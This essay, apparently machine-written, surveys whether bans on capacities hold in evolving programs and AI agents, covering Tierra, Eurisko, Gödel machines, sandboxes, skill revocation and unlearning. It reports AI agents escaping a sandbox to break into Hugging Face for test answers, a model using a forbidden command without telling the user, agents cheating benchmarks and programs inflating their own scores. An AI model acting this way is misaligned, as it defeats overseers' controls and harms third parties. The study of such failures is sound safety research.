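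The offspring had no copying routine. When it called for one, the search could find a neighbour's, which the offspring then ran. It had less code to copy than its host, which gave it an advantage in worlds that favoured small programs. Ray confirmed that the 45-instruction program could not reproduce alone but could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely, so testing it only in isolation would not have revealed that it could reproduce.

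Later programs, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the hyper-parasite's location and size into the parasite's processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. The write protection never failed. It prevented programs from overwriting each other, but a program could still take over another's processor without writing to its memory. Ray wanted a rich ecology and had not tried to prevent exploitation, so this was not a failed ban, but it shows that a rule against one form of interference can leave others open.

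Removing the parasites would have reduced the community's diversity. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host program, and 8 sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he started the same community with one parasite added, 16 sizes survived, counting the parasite. He describes only one run of each kind, so the exact numbers may be partly due to chance.

Ray also tried to switch off evolution itself. Tierra normally flipped bits at random and occasionally executed instructions incorrectly. For his ecological experiments, Ray set the mutation rate to zero, but evolution continued when parasites were present because they copied sloppily and moved pieces of code between programs. He had not worked out exactly how they scrambled the code, and he had to add a rule that programs must breed true, with offspring that matched their parents. Like Ofria's last rule, this one applied to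 the outcome, so it covered sources of change that Ray had not planned for.

A short experiment can miss the harm that stopping mutation does to performance. In a separate experiment, researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, and it fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms without them did better in the short run, but the population could no longer adapt and performed much worse in the long run.

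### Why Tierra's organisms stayed inside

Ray warned in *The Virtual Computer* that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. To keep them from escaping, he ran Tierra on a virtual computer, which is software that imitates a machine nobody has built. He claimed in *The Virtual Machine* (1996) that this gave "absolute security" because the organisms were only data on any ordinary computer, like a text file.

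Thomas Ray planned a version of Tierra that would let organisms move between computers on a network. *Containment* (Ray, 1995) explains that the Tierra software, which did not evolve, would carry the organisms, and that they could neither sense nor reach the real machines. Sun Microsystems hired an outside security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project.

No escape appears in these accounts, partly because of the barrier and partly because crossing it brought no reward. Organisms in Tierra competed for processor time and memory inside the virtual computer. Altering something outside would have helped an organism leave more descendants only if it gained more of either resource, and a mutation that took it part of the way out would have given it no advantage. The parasite, by contrast, required only one altered bit and had an advantage as soon as it appeared.

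Tierra's organisms did violate the intent of a rule when doing so gave them an advantage. In one world, Ray gave each program processor time in proportion to the memory it occupied, to avoid favouring large or small programs. After 15 billion instructions, he found a program of 36 instructions that reserved space for 72 and so received twice the processor time its length warranted.

Other evolved programs have also raised their scores through effects outside their task. In one software repair experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code gave perfect marks to it and the other candidates. In a noughts and crosses tournament on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making extremely distant moves. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include these moves,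 ran out of memory and crashed.

A flaw in Tierra's software that gave organisms extra processor time could have spread in the same way. Ray's record supports confidence only in a barrier that organisms gain nothing by crossing, not in absolute security. For the network version, he planned to cap each organism's traffic and, if the load was still too high, to penalize organisms for using the network so that they would evolve to use it less.

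Containing the programs in a virtual computer slowed them down. Ray estimated that a real computer built on Tierra's principles would run about a hundred times faster. But random changes almost always break ordinary machine code, and Ray doubted that programs written in it could evolve much at all. He designed the virtual computer's language to tolerate such changes, and programs did evolve in it.

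### How often bans fail

The collected anecdotes show that a capacity can return, or that a new route can replace it, but they cannot show how often, because people had little reason to submit cases where a ban worked at the first attempt. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* suggests surveying researchers to find out how common surprises are. It also describes an opposite bias in scientific papers, which usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out the failed attempts before it. Anyone who reads only those papers will think bans are easier than they are.

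Several bans in the collection did work after some fixes. When GenProg, a system that evolves fixes for faulty software, was given a limit on processor time, it produced programs that slept for ever. Asked to repair a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. In each case the researchers changed the scoring or forbade certain behaviour, and GenProg eventually repaired the programs properly. In the video game NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls. After the developers fixed the bug that allowed this, the robots went round the walls instead.

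These repairs worked when the system could find a legitimate solution and the cheat no longer raised fitness. A similar repair failed in a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search first put all the atoms at the same point in space, and when the physicists ruled that out, it returned another arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration, so it is unknown whether further corrections would have worked.

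Repeated experiments give better evidence about how often an outcome occurs. Discover describes an experiment in which the Avida team studied equals, an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit. The shortest version Ofria could write took 19 lines, far too many for random mutation to assemble at once. The team rewarded simple operations a little and complex ones more, and ran 50 populations for 16,000 generations each. Equals evolved in 23 of them, but it never evolved when the team removed the rewards for simpler operations.

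Withholding the intermediate rewards thus kept a complex capacity from evolving, but it also stopped encouraging the simpler ones. The result also depended heavily on the environment. When Ofria restored the rewards but limited the supply of numbers for each operation, several kinds of organism evolved side by side, and every population acquired the equals operation in about a fifth of the time.

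## Programs that rewrite themselves under restrictions

Organisms in Avida evolved ways around Ofria's rule against fast copying, but they could not edit the rule because it ran outside them. A program that rewrites its own code can also change its safeguard if the safeguard is in the part of the code it can edit.

A program can remove its own restrictions even if it has no goal of escaping control. Suppose it tries out changes to its code and keeps those that raise its score, and one line blocks an action that would raise the score. A version without that line scores higher, so the program keeps that version. A line that blocks score-lowering mistakes will tend to stay, because versions without it do worse. The safeguards most at risk are therefore the ones that reduce the score most, as measured by V − V'.

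### Eurisko and rule H59

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes an early case, a program he began planning in 1976. Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". It stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another or create a new one. Each heuristic had a Worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with its record of usefulness.

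Eurisko was good at finding loopholes. In 1981 it won a national tournament of the war game Traveller with a fleet it had designed with Lenat. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, exploited the way it was scored. It quickly reached a Worth of 999, and Lenat watched it closely to find out why. Whenever Eurisko came up with a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) describes what appears to be the same heuristic and adds that it did nothing useful.

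Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly difficult to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might put there. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

He does not list what this layer covered, measure how it affected the program's performance or report whether it worked. His description of H59 suggests that an effective layer had to control or check the record of who had discovered what, as well as protect the code that calculated Worth. H59 changed that record without changing the code, so protecting the code alone would not have stopped it.

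The protected layer may have done little harm to Eurisko's performance if it covered only control code, the part that chooses tasks and heuristics. Lenat had originally let Eurisko modify that code, and he says that its attempts always resulted in bugs.

Even if no later heuristic repeated the trick, the layer might not be the reason. During the Traveller work, Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time and deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable.

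Eurisko also showed functional entanglement, because learning a useful task taught it another dangerous capacity. While studying Lisp, the language it was written in, it found that it could sometimes save time by replacing one test of equality with a faster one. Comparing the two tests led it to the concept of an atom, a basic item of data in Lisp. It could then wreck the environment it ran in by overwriting data attached to atoms. Lenat writes that once Eurisko had this capability, "it was hard to prevent it from happening".

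Eurisko also wrote restrictions for itself, and some of them lasted. It once tried to generalise a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions, which was a mistake. It then generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake, gave each only some chance of being followed, and recorded how well they did. The rule against replacing "and" with "or" became permanent. Eurisko could still edit it like any other rule, but the rule prevented wasted effort, so removing it brought no reward.

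Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily for Lenat, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted, but Eurisko could have deleted a safeguard written as an ordinary heuristic just as easily.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, described in Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite nearly any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help.

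One part of its initial program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function, which is a formula for how well it is doing. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

expected utility of making the rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the program as it is

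If the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search for a better one. A proof that a rewrite is better than keeping the current program therefore also shows that the machine should not wait for another rewrite. This prevents it from giving up a larger gain later for a small one now.

The machine can also rewrite the proof searcher. In a world where it earns the most reward by pressing one lever forever, it may delete the searcher to save time. It may also change its utility function if it first proves that the change is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber stresses that the machine can modify all of its software, although the hardware prevents it from changing a few items, such as the clock.

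The proof requirement therefore doesn't switch off any particular capacity. If the machine can prove that a dangerous ability would raise expected utility, it will acquire that ability. A designer who wants to prevent this has to prohibit the ability in the utility function, and then faces the problem of gaps that Yudkowsky described.

The requirement rules out every improvement that the machine cannot prove. Some improvements have no proof from a given set of axioms, and others have proofs that take more time or memory to find than the machine has. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. But people often adopt a change because they have tried it and it worked. Zhang and colleagues think that proof is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Their example is a coding agent that gets a new testing tool. The tool looks useful, but if it was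 designed for one set-up, it may confuse the agent in another. If the machine cannot prove any improvement, V' is the score of the program it started with.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found a further difficulty in a very similar design. Their agent takes a default action unless it can prove that an alternative is at least as good. To justify installing a successor that works the same way, the agent would have to reason that the successor acts only on what it can prove, and that whatever it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. An agent whose successor uses the same proof system may therefore be unable to justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

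Adding the missing trust as an axiom leads to a worse problem. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. So it waits, every successor waits for the same reason, and nobody ever presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss partial solutions. In one, each version uses a weaker proof system than the one before, which the stronger system can prove reliable. Each rewrite drops a level, so an agent that starts at level seven can justify only seven rewrites. Another solution allows rewrites to continue indefinitely, but each version can rely on the next one's proofs only for certain kinds of statement, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world".

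### Replacing the proof with a test

Most self-improving programs now use a test instead of a proof to check the updates they propose. An automated gate, such as a set of test tasks or another model acting as reviewer, accepts or rejects each update. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

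No gate can accept every program that improves on the current one and reject every program that doesn't. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and any program that outputs 1 counts as an improvement. A candidate program can run the gate on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. A gate that makes random choices has the same problem, even if it only has to be right two times in three.

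Protecting the gate's code does not make its decisions reliable, because the candidate can get past the gate without editing it, just by predicting what it will decide. Moser and colleagues write that, in practice, self-improving systems routinely exploit the checks on them instead of improving.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show how often a gate will be wrong about ordinary updates. A designer can also choose whether to risk accepting bad updates or rejecting good ones. A gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one but also blocks all improvement, while a cautious gate blocks less of it.

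Limiting the test makes it reliable in a narrower sense. A gate that runs a fixed number of candidates for a fixed time each can find an improvement in the score measured within that time whenever there is one. But Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates in which this limited score rises at every step while the true score falls, so a gate can work exactly as its designer specified and still let the program get steadily worse.

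### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine is a practical system of this kind. It started with one simple agent that could run commands and view or edit whole files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. The agent studied the logs from its tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version on ten coding tasks, and on more if it did well.

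The agents developed better ways to edit files, such as replacing a particular piece of text. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. Besides the gain on SWE-bench, the score on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes also helped when the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that had played no part in the run. With it, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

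Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a gate that required every change to raise the score immediately would have rejected both.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much self-modification contributed by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system. In the restricted version, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so an agent that had become better at coding could not use its new skill to write the next modification. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full system did better on both sets of tasks. The performance loss grew over time, so a short trial would have understated it.

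This ablation only partly switched off self-modification, because the agents' code still changed. A complete ban would have eliminated the run's entire gain of 30 percentage points on SWE-bench. The ability to rewrite code is the source of both the risk and the gain, so a designer cannot remove it and keep the improvement.

The agents could not edit the archive, but their performance depended on it. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and always modified the latest working version, the system made very little progress on SWE-bench, because one bad change made later improvements harder. The agents might have done better still with an archive they could improve, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later work.

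The agents also worked in a sandbox under time limits, and the archive recorded their changes. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. For future systems, they suggest an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest, similar to what Lenat built about forty years earlier.

Later systems have changed different parts of the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose researchers supplied a new rule for choosing which agents to develop, based on how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. Other systems let the program edit more of itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that both Gödel Agent and the 2026 system Hyperagents can edit the procedure that makes the modifications, with gains across several kinds of task.

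Once the program can edit that procedure, the main parts a designer can still lock are the language model, the tests and the rule that decides which versions survive. If the program could also edit the tests or that rule, it would have the kind of access that made H59 so hard to stop.

### Restrictions inside and outside the editable code

These cases suggest that a restriction the program can edit will last only while it does not lower the score, whereas one the program cannot edit can last even when it lowers the score. Eurisko's rule about "and" and "or" fits the first part of this hypothesis, and Ofria's lineage check fits the second.

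A restriction must be out of the program's reach, but it must also measure the right thing and rely on information the program cannot falsify. Avida's organisms could not edit Ofria's earlier tests, yet they evolved to pass them.

A direct test would use one self-modifying program and one safeguard that lowers the program's score. The safeguard would be in the editable code in half the runs and outside it in the other half. The experimenter would count the runs that ended with the safeguard still working and compare the scores. If the safeguard failed equally often in both places, the hypothesis would be wrong.

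The existing records cannot replace that experiment. H59 proves that a program can inflate its own rating without being told to, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens. Lenat presented H59 as an example of a strange bug, and he could not have described cheating he didn't notice. His account also gives no way to separate the effect of the protected code from that of his regular deletions. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a controlled comparison, but for a useful ability rather than a dangerous one. The lack of harmful behaviour in its runs is weak evidence about its safeguards, because the coding tasks gave the agents little reason to do harm.

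Researchers may now be able to repeat the Eurisko experiment. Lenat's source code turned up in a Stanford archive after his death in 2023, and *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that a user has run the program "with almost no changes". If the code includes the protected layer, researchers could check what it covered, then run Eurisko with and without it and count how often a heuristic like H59 takes over.

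## Agents with blocked access, withheld tools or revoked skills

Lenat's protected code kept Eurisko out of a small part of itself. Developers of current agents often isolate the whole agent instead by running it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with a limited set of files and programs and little or no network access. Ray's virtual computer for Tierra was an early example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation.

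A sandbox, like any block on access, limits what an agent can reach but leaves its abilities intact. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes permission to use a tool from the ability to use it, and describes ToolDelete, a method that targets the ability by changing the model's weights. In one test on a small model trained to use tools, ToolDelete targeted a fifth of those tools. Performance on them fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance on the others went from 73.1 to 73.3. The model kept more than a third of its original score on the targeted tools, whereas withdrawing permission can stop all use of a tool while the block lasts.

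A developer can claim that a sandbox switches off a dangerous capacity without lowering performance only if the task does not require what the sandbox blocks and the agent cannot get past the sandbox. If the task does require it, the agent either scores lower or gains by finding a way around the block.

### Scores with and without tools

Running the same model with and without its tools shows how much a task depends on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5 gives several such pairs:

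| Test | Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArxivMath | Recent research mathematics | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about professional documents | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 56.3% | 64.7% |
| Chartography | Reading specialised charts | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| BenchCAD | Writing code that recreates a part from pictures (overlap with the true shape, from 0 to 1) | 0.366 | 0.821 |

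Withholding tools lowered the model's score by half a point in mathematics and by more than 50 points in reading charts. A developer who tested only mathematics would conclude that withholding tools barely affects performance.

None of these pairs isolates the effect of network access. In Humanity's Last Exam, the tools included web search and code execution, so either may have produced the 8.4-point gain. A fair comparison is hard because an agent with a network connection can look up the answers. *DoGBench* (2026), a test in which agents update software documentation, blocks the internet for this reason. In an earlier version, 31% of runs fetched the original change from the web, even though the testers had disguised where the task came from. Another 6% copied from other agents' earlier work on the same machine. An agent that scores lower without a network may have lost a useful source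 of information or only a way to cheat.

Testers have different ways of dealing with agents that look up test answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, had another model review the transcripts, and marked confirmed cases of copying as wrong. Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult computer tasks, leaves the internet open because its makers think that agents show their abilities best with all their tools. They tell agents not to search for solutions, an instruction they call "surprisingly effective".

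Removing a single tool from a coding agent often has little effect on its performance. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent worked with its usual tools, with a command line but no file-editing tools, and with only a tool for running code. The share of tasks solved varied by less than three percentage points between set-ups. The cost of running the agents changed more. On software repair tasks, Codex was 19.9% cheaper with only the code tool than with its usual ones. Claude Code was 14.4% more expensive, though that difference could be due to chance.

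Withholding the editing tools did not remove the agents' capacity to edit. They kept their scores without the tools because they could still edit files by writing commands or code.

Models can now find such substitutes more easily. Yang and colleagues recount that SWE-agent, a 2024 agent, scored 10.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench with specially designed tools than with a plain command line. A later agent solved more than 74% of a checked subset of SWE-bench with the command line alone. In *Lita* (2025), strong models also did well with only a command line, while weaker ones still needed dedicated editing tools. As models improve, withholding a narrow tool therefore reduces performance less, but it also does less to stop the model from doing what the tool was for.

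Some tasks may not need the blocked function. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), two small coding agents worked on 30 software tasks with and without the programs that run a project's tests. One agent solved 17 tasks with them and 19 without, and the other solved 17 either way. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest loss, but the results give no sign that the agents depended on running the tests.

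### A drawing the model could not view

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July 2026, describes a model that rebuilt a function its testers had withheld. The task came from FrontierBench, an early name for the third version of Terminal-Bench. The model had to write code to recreate a machine part in FreeCAD, a 3D design program, from a drawing. The testers gave it no way to view the drawing, but it could still open the image file as data and read each pixel's numerical values.

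Opus 5 wrote its own computer-vision program to extract the part's geometry from the pixels, then used that to reconstruct the whole part. Anthropic reports that the model succeeded repeatedly and that no competing model with the same set-up solved the task after five attempts. The announcement gives no success rate for Opus 5, and companies choose favourable examples when they launch a product, so the case shows that a model can do this but not how often.

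The model broke no rule, because nobody had forbidden it to work out what the drawing contained. But the case resembles the robot arm with the disabled gripper. The testers had removed one mechanism, but the task still rewarded its function, and the model could perform that function with what remained. The testers could have blocked the function itself only by taking away the image file or the ability to run code, and the model needed both for the task.

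*MKA* (2026) measured how much performance a model loses when it has to build such substitutes. It tested Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, on professional tasks with and without its image-viewing tool. Without the tool, the model could still search the web, run code and use text-extraction software on images. Its overall score fell by 4.58 percentage points, and it took 1.28 times as many turns and produced 1.40 times as much text. In some runs, it redrew parts of an image as patterns of text characters so that it could read them.

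The 4.58-point drop understates how much the tasks depended on vision if the model found substitutes that partly made up for the missing images. To measure the full dependence, a tester would have to block those substitutes too. The extra turns and text are a warning sign of substitution, because a model that simply did without the images would have had less reason to work longer.

A substitute for a lost capacity can even work better than an awkward version of that capacity. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent tried to improve a robot's performance on an object-moving task. The agent succeeded soonest when it could see images directly, later when it had no vision at all, and later still when it had to call a separate program to describe each image. Without images, it could apparently infer enough from the robot's other records, while the repeated calls slowed it down.

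Code cannot replace vision in every task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles that require repeated, directed looking. The best model without tools solved 10.6% of them, while the best coding agent solved 50.6% and did particularly well on puzzles that it could turn into cropping and measuring. All three coding agents scored zero on a puzzle that required counting tangled loops. Withholding vision might therefore block tasks like counting the loops but not tasks like the machine part, so a developer would have to test each kind separately.

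### Skills rebuilt from leftovers

Opus 5 had to invent its substitute, but an agent that has been working for some time may already have most of what it needs on its computer. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after an operator revokes one of an agent's skills, which might be a helper program, a description of a tool or a written procedure. The operator revokes a skill by deleting its entry from the list of skills the agent can use, but traces may remain in archived files, the agent's memory and records of earlier tasks.

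Shan and colleagues built 160 simulated cases with dummy data. In 88 of them, the agent could use leftovers to rebuild a revoked skill. Another 64 were permitted tasks, and the remaining 8 were harmless cases that looked like a rebuild. A skill counted as rebuilt only if there was a visible effect, such as a saved helper program, a new entry in the tool list or a recorded use of the skill. Reading the leftovers or discussing the skill did not count.

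When the only defence was deleting the skill's entry, the agent rebuilt the skill in all 88 cases. Shan and colleagues do not report how often the agent could use the skills before revocation, so there is no before-and-after comparison.

Their defence, also called OBLIVION, has two stages. It first deletes leftovers from several places, including the agent's memory, files and task records. It then labels any material derived from leftovers it missed, and tracks that material as the agent summarises or rewrites it. The agent may still read an old record, because the defence intervenes only when the agent is about to save the material as a lasting helper, register it as a tool or run it.

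Shan and colleagues compared OBLIVION with their own earlier rules and with versions they had built of three existing defences, StruQ, ClawGuard and Task Shield. They also tested each on a separate set of permitted tasks that closely resembled rebuilding a skill:

| Defence after revocation | Skills rebuilt (of 88) | Permitted tasks passed (of 64) | Look-alike tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 64 | 84.4% |
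| Earlier rules | 66 | 63 | 75.0% |
| StruQ | 88 | 0 | 81.3% |
| ClawGuard | 40 | 64 | 78.5% |
| Task Shield | 0 | 0 | 80.6% |
| OBLIVION | 10 | 64 | 74.2% |

StruQ, which separates trusted instructions from untrusted text, prevented no rebuilds and failed every permitted task in the main set. Task Shield prevented every rebuild but failed all of those tasks too, because its checks could treat building a harmless helper as straying from the user's goal. OBLIVION passed every permitted task in that set but lost about 10 percentage points on the look-alike tasks. As with the Wikipedia models that lost biology, the damage was greatest close to the target. A more aggressive version of the clean-up and tracking passed only 18.8% of the look-alikes.

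The drop from 88 rebuilds to 10 may overstate the protection a real system would get. OBLIVION blocked an action in only 8% of the 160 cases, or about 13, so blocking alone cannot explain a drop of 78. In another 46%, it recorded a warning and let the action continue. Shan and colleagues caution that such warnings do not guarantee enforcement in a deployed system.

The study's 88 cases were designed so that the deleted skill could be rebuilt. In a further test, a live language model wrote responses and plans, but fixed programs still worked out the results. The study therefore shows that deleting a skill's entry is not enough when suitable leftovers remain, but not how often a working agent would use them.

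OBLIVION also checks only for material that comes from leftovers. An agent that could write the helper from scratch wouldn't need leftovers, just as Opus 5 didn't need an existing vision program. Testing an agent that had never had the skill on the same tasks would be a useful comparison. If that agent built the skill about as often, better clean-up would make little difference, and the operator would have to block what the skill does.

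### Barriers under pressure

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) stated that its models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking skills, for which it had reduced their safeguards. OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal service for installing software. They got past this limit and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

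Neither condition for safe isolation held. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents were able to get past it. The test also gave them a reason to look outside the sandbox. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that cannot solve a task by permitted means can score only by breaking the rules, which gives it an incentive to break them.

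The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI found that most of them had already got the required answer by cheating, but wrongly believed the scoring also checked how they had found it. The pressure on an agent that reasons about its score therefore depends on the gain it expects, and a designer who calculates only the true gain can underestimate that pressure.

How the developer sets up a model also affects how likely it is to try to get past a barrier. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking tasks. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This setup makes attempts to break the sandbox less likely but doesn't make the sandbox more secure.

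OpenAI tightened its controls after the incident "at the cost of research velocity" and later reported significant costs and delays. It gave no figure for isolation alone, and it was also pausing some training and moving staff to safety work at the time.

An incident like this proves that one barrier failed against particular models, but not how often barriers hold, because nobody knows how many other sandboxed runs passed without trouble. Counts of known incidents can also miss failures. One OpenAI team saw agents with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

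Estimating how reliable a barrier is requires the number of runs, the number in which an agent tried to get past it, and the number in which one succeeded. Anthropic has published some of these data for Opus 5. While monitoring internal use, it found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. In one case, an early version tried to search the web from a sandbox using a method similar to one that had worked for another model elsewhere. The attempt failed because this sandbox did not have the same flaw. The 0.01% figure covers how often the model tried, not how often it succeeded. A low rate across mostly ordinary work also does not predict what agents will do when they are stuck on an impossible task.

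Instructions can restrict an agent too, but only if it follows them. Yang and colleagues could not switch off one of Codex's editing tools, so they told the agent not to use it. Forbidden calls made up less than 1% of all calls. Codex had other ways to edit files, so obeying hardly hindered it. In Anthropic's monitoring, a nearly finished version of Opus 5 could not open a web page with its permitted tools. Its instructions ruled out using a certain command to fetch pages, but it reasoned that this rule would make such pages impossible to use, and it used the command without telling the user.

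These two cases involve different models and rules, so they only suggest that agents break a restriction more often when they cannot finish the task otherwise. Testers could check this by giving one agent, in the same sandbox, equal numbers of tasks that can and cannot be solved within the restriction, then counting how often it tries to get past the restriction and how often it succeeds. If the agent tried equally often on both kinds of task, the explanation would be wrong.

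## Unlearning experiments on trained language models

Unlike a block on an agent's access, unlearning changes the model's weights, so the change stays with every copy.

Researchers first wanted unlearning as a way to remove personal data. Retraining a model without someone's records is expensive, so from 2015 computer scientists looked for cheaper ways to get the same result, and privacy laws in Europe and California gave them a reason to. Others later tried to delete whole subjects, such as a model's information about the Harry Potter books. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

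The new aim is harder to specify than a privacy request, which identifies the records to delete, because nobody can list every document that might help someone make a weapon. Li and colleagues therefore wanted a method that could use a sample of papers to remove dangerous knowledge, including knowledge missing from the sample. They did not train it on the questions they used to test it.

Li and colleagues' test, WMDP, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing real weapons instructions would have helped attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or is one component of it. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an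 attacker. They add that a high score does not prove a model dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

"The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning" describes attempts to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from language models. Chemistry was excluded because it was unclear whether the gain in safety would outweigh the loss in performance.

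### How RMU works

Li and colleagues called their method representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Each layer of a language model turns every token in a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU fine-tunes the model so that one layer produces the wrong activations on dangerous text and the usual ones on ordinary text.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses a layer and draws a random direction u, which is a list of random numbers scaled to length 1. This direction stays the same throughout. Training then minimises a sum of two errors:

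forget loss = average over tokens t of dangerous text of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens t of ordinary text of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

M_new(t) is the layer's activations in the model under training, and M_old(t) is the same for the frozen copy. c sets how far the random target lies from zero, and α sets how much weight ordinary text gets. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance.

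In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token of dangerous text currently gives (1, 2), so its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61. A token of ordinary text used to give (3, 1) and now gives (3, 1.5), so its squared distance from its old value is 0.25. With α at 100, the total loss is 61 + 100 × 0.25 = 86. Training reduces the loss by moving the dangerous token's activation towards (6, 8) and the ordinary token's activation back towards (3, 1).

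Li and colleagues adjusted only three layers. Their dangerous text came from biology papers and from documents on the code-sharing site GitHub, and their ordinary text came from Wikipedia. They also collected general biology and computing texts to preserve the model's knowledge of those subjects, but RMU worked better without them, because using text so close to the target restored some of what the model was supposed to lose.

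RMU may work because the large activations it produces are hard for later layers to process. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, partly supports this explanation. Removing the "junk" from an RMU model's activations made it coherent again on hazardous topics and restored much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge, so the junk accounts for only part of RMU's effect.

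The direction of the push also matters. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, point out that among thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any meaningful one, so it adds noise without content. They replaced it with a direction associated with truthfulness. In Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, the WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, close to the 25.6% they got with a random direction. Scores on a test of truthfulness rose by about 5 to 7 points on average. When they used a direction running from negative to positive sentiment, the model recognised 43.9% of negative sentences as negative, down from 82.5%. Neither WMDP nor a test of general knowledge would detect this kind of side effect.

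### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
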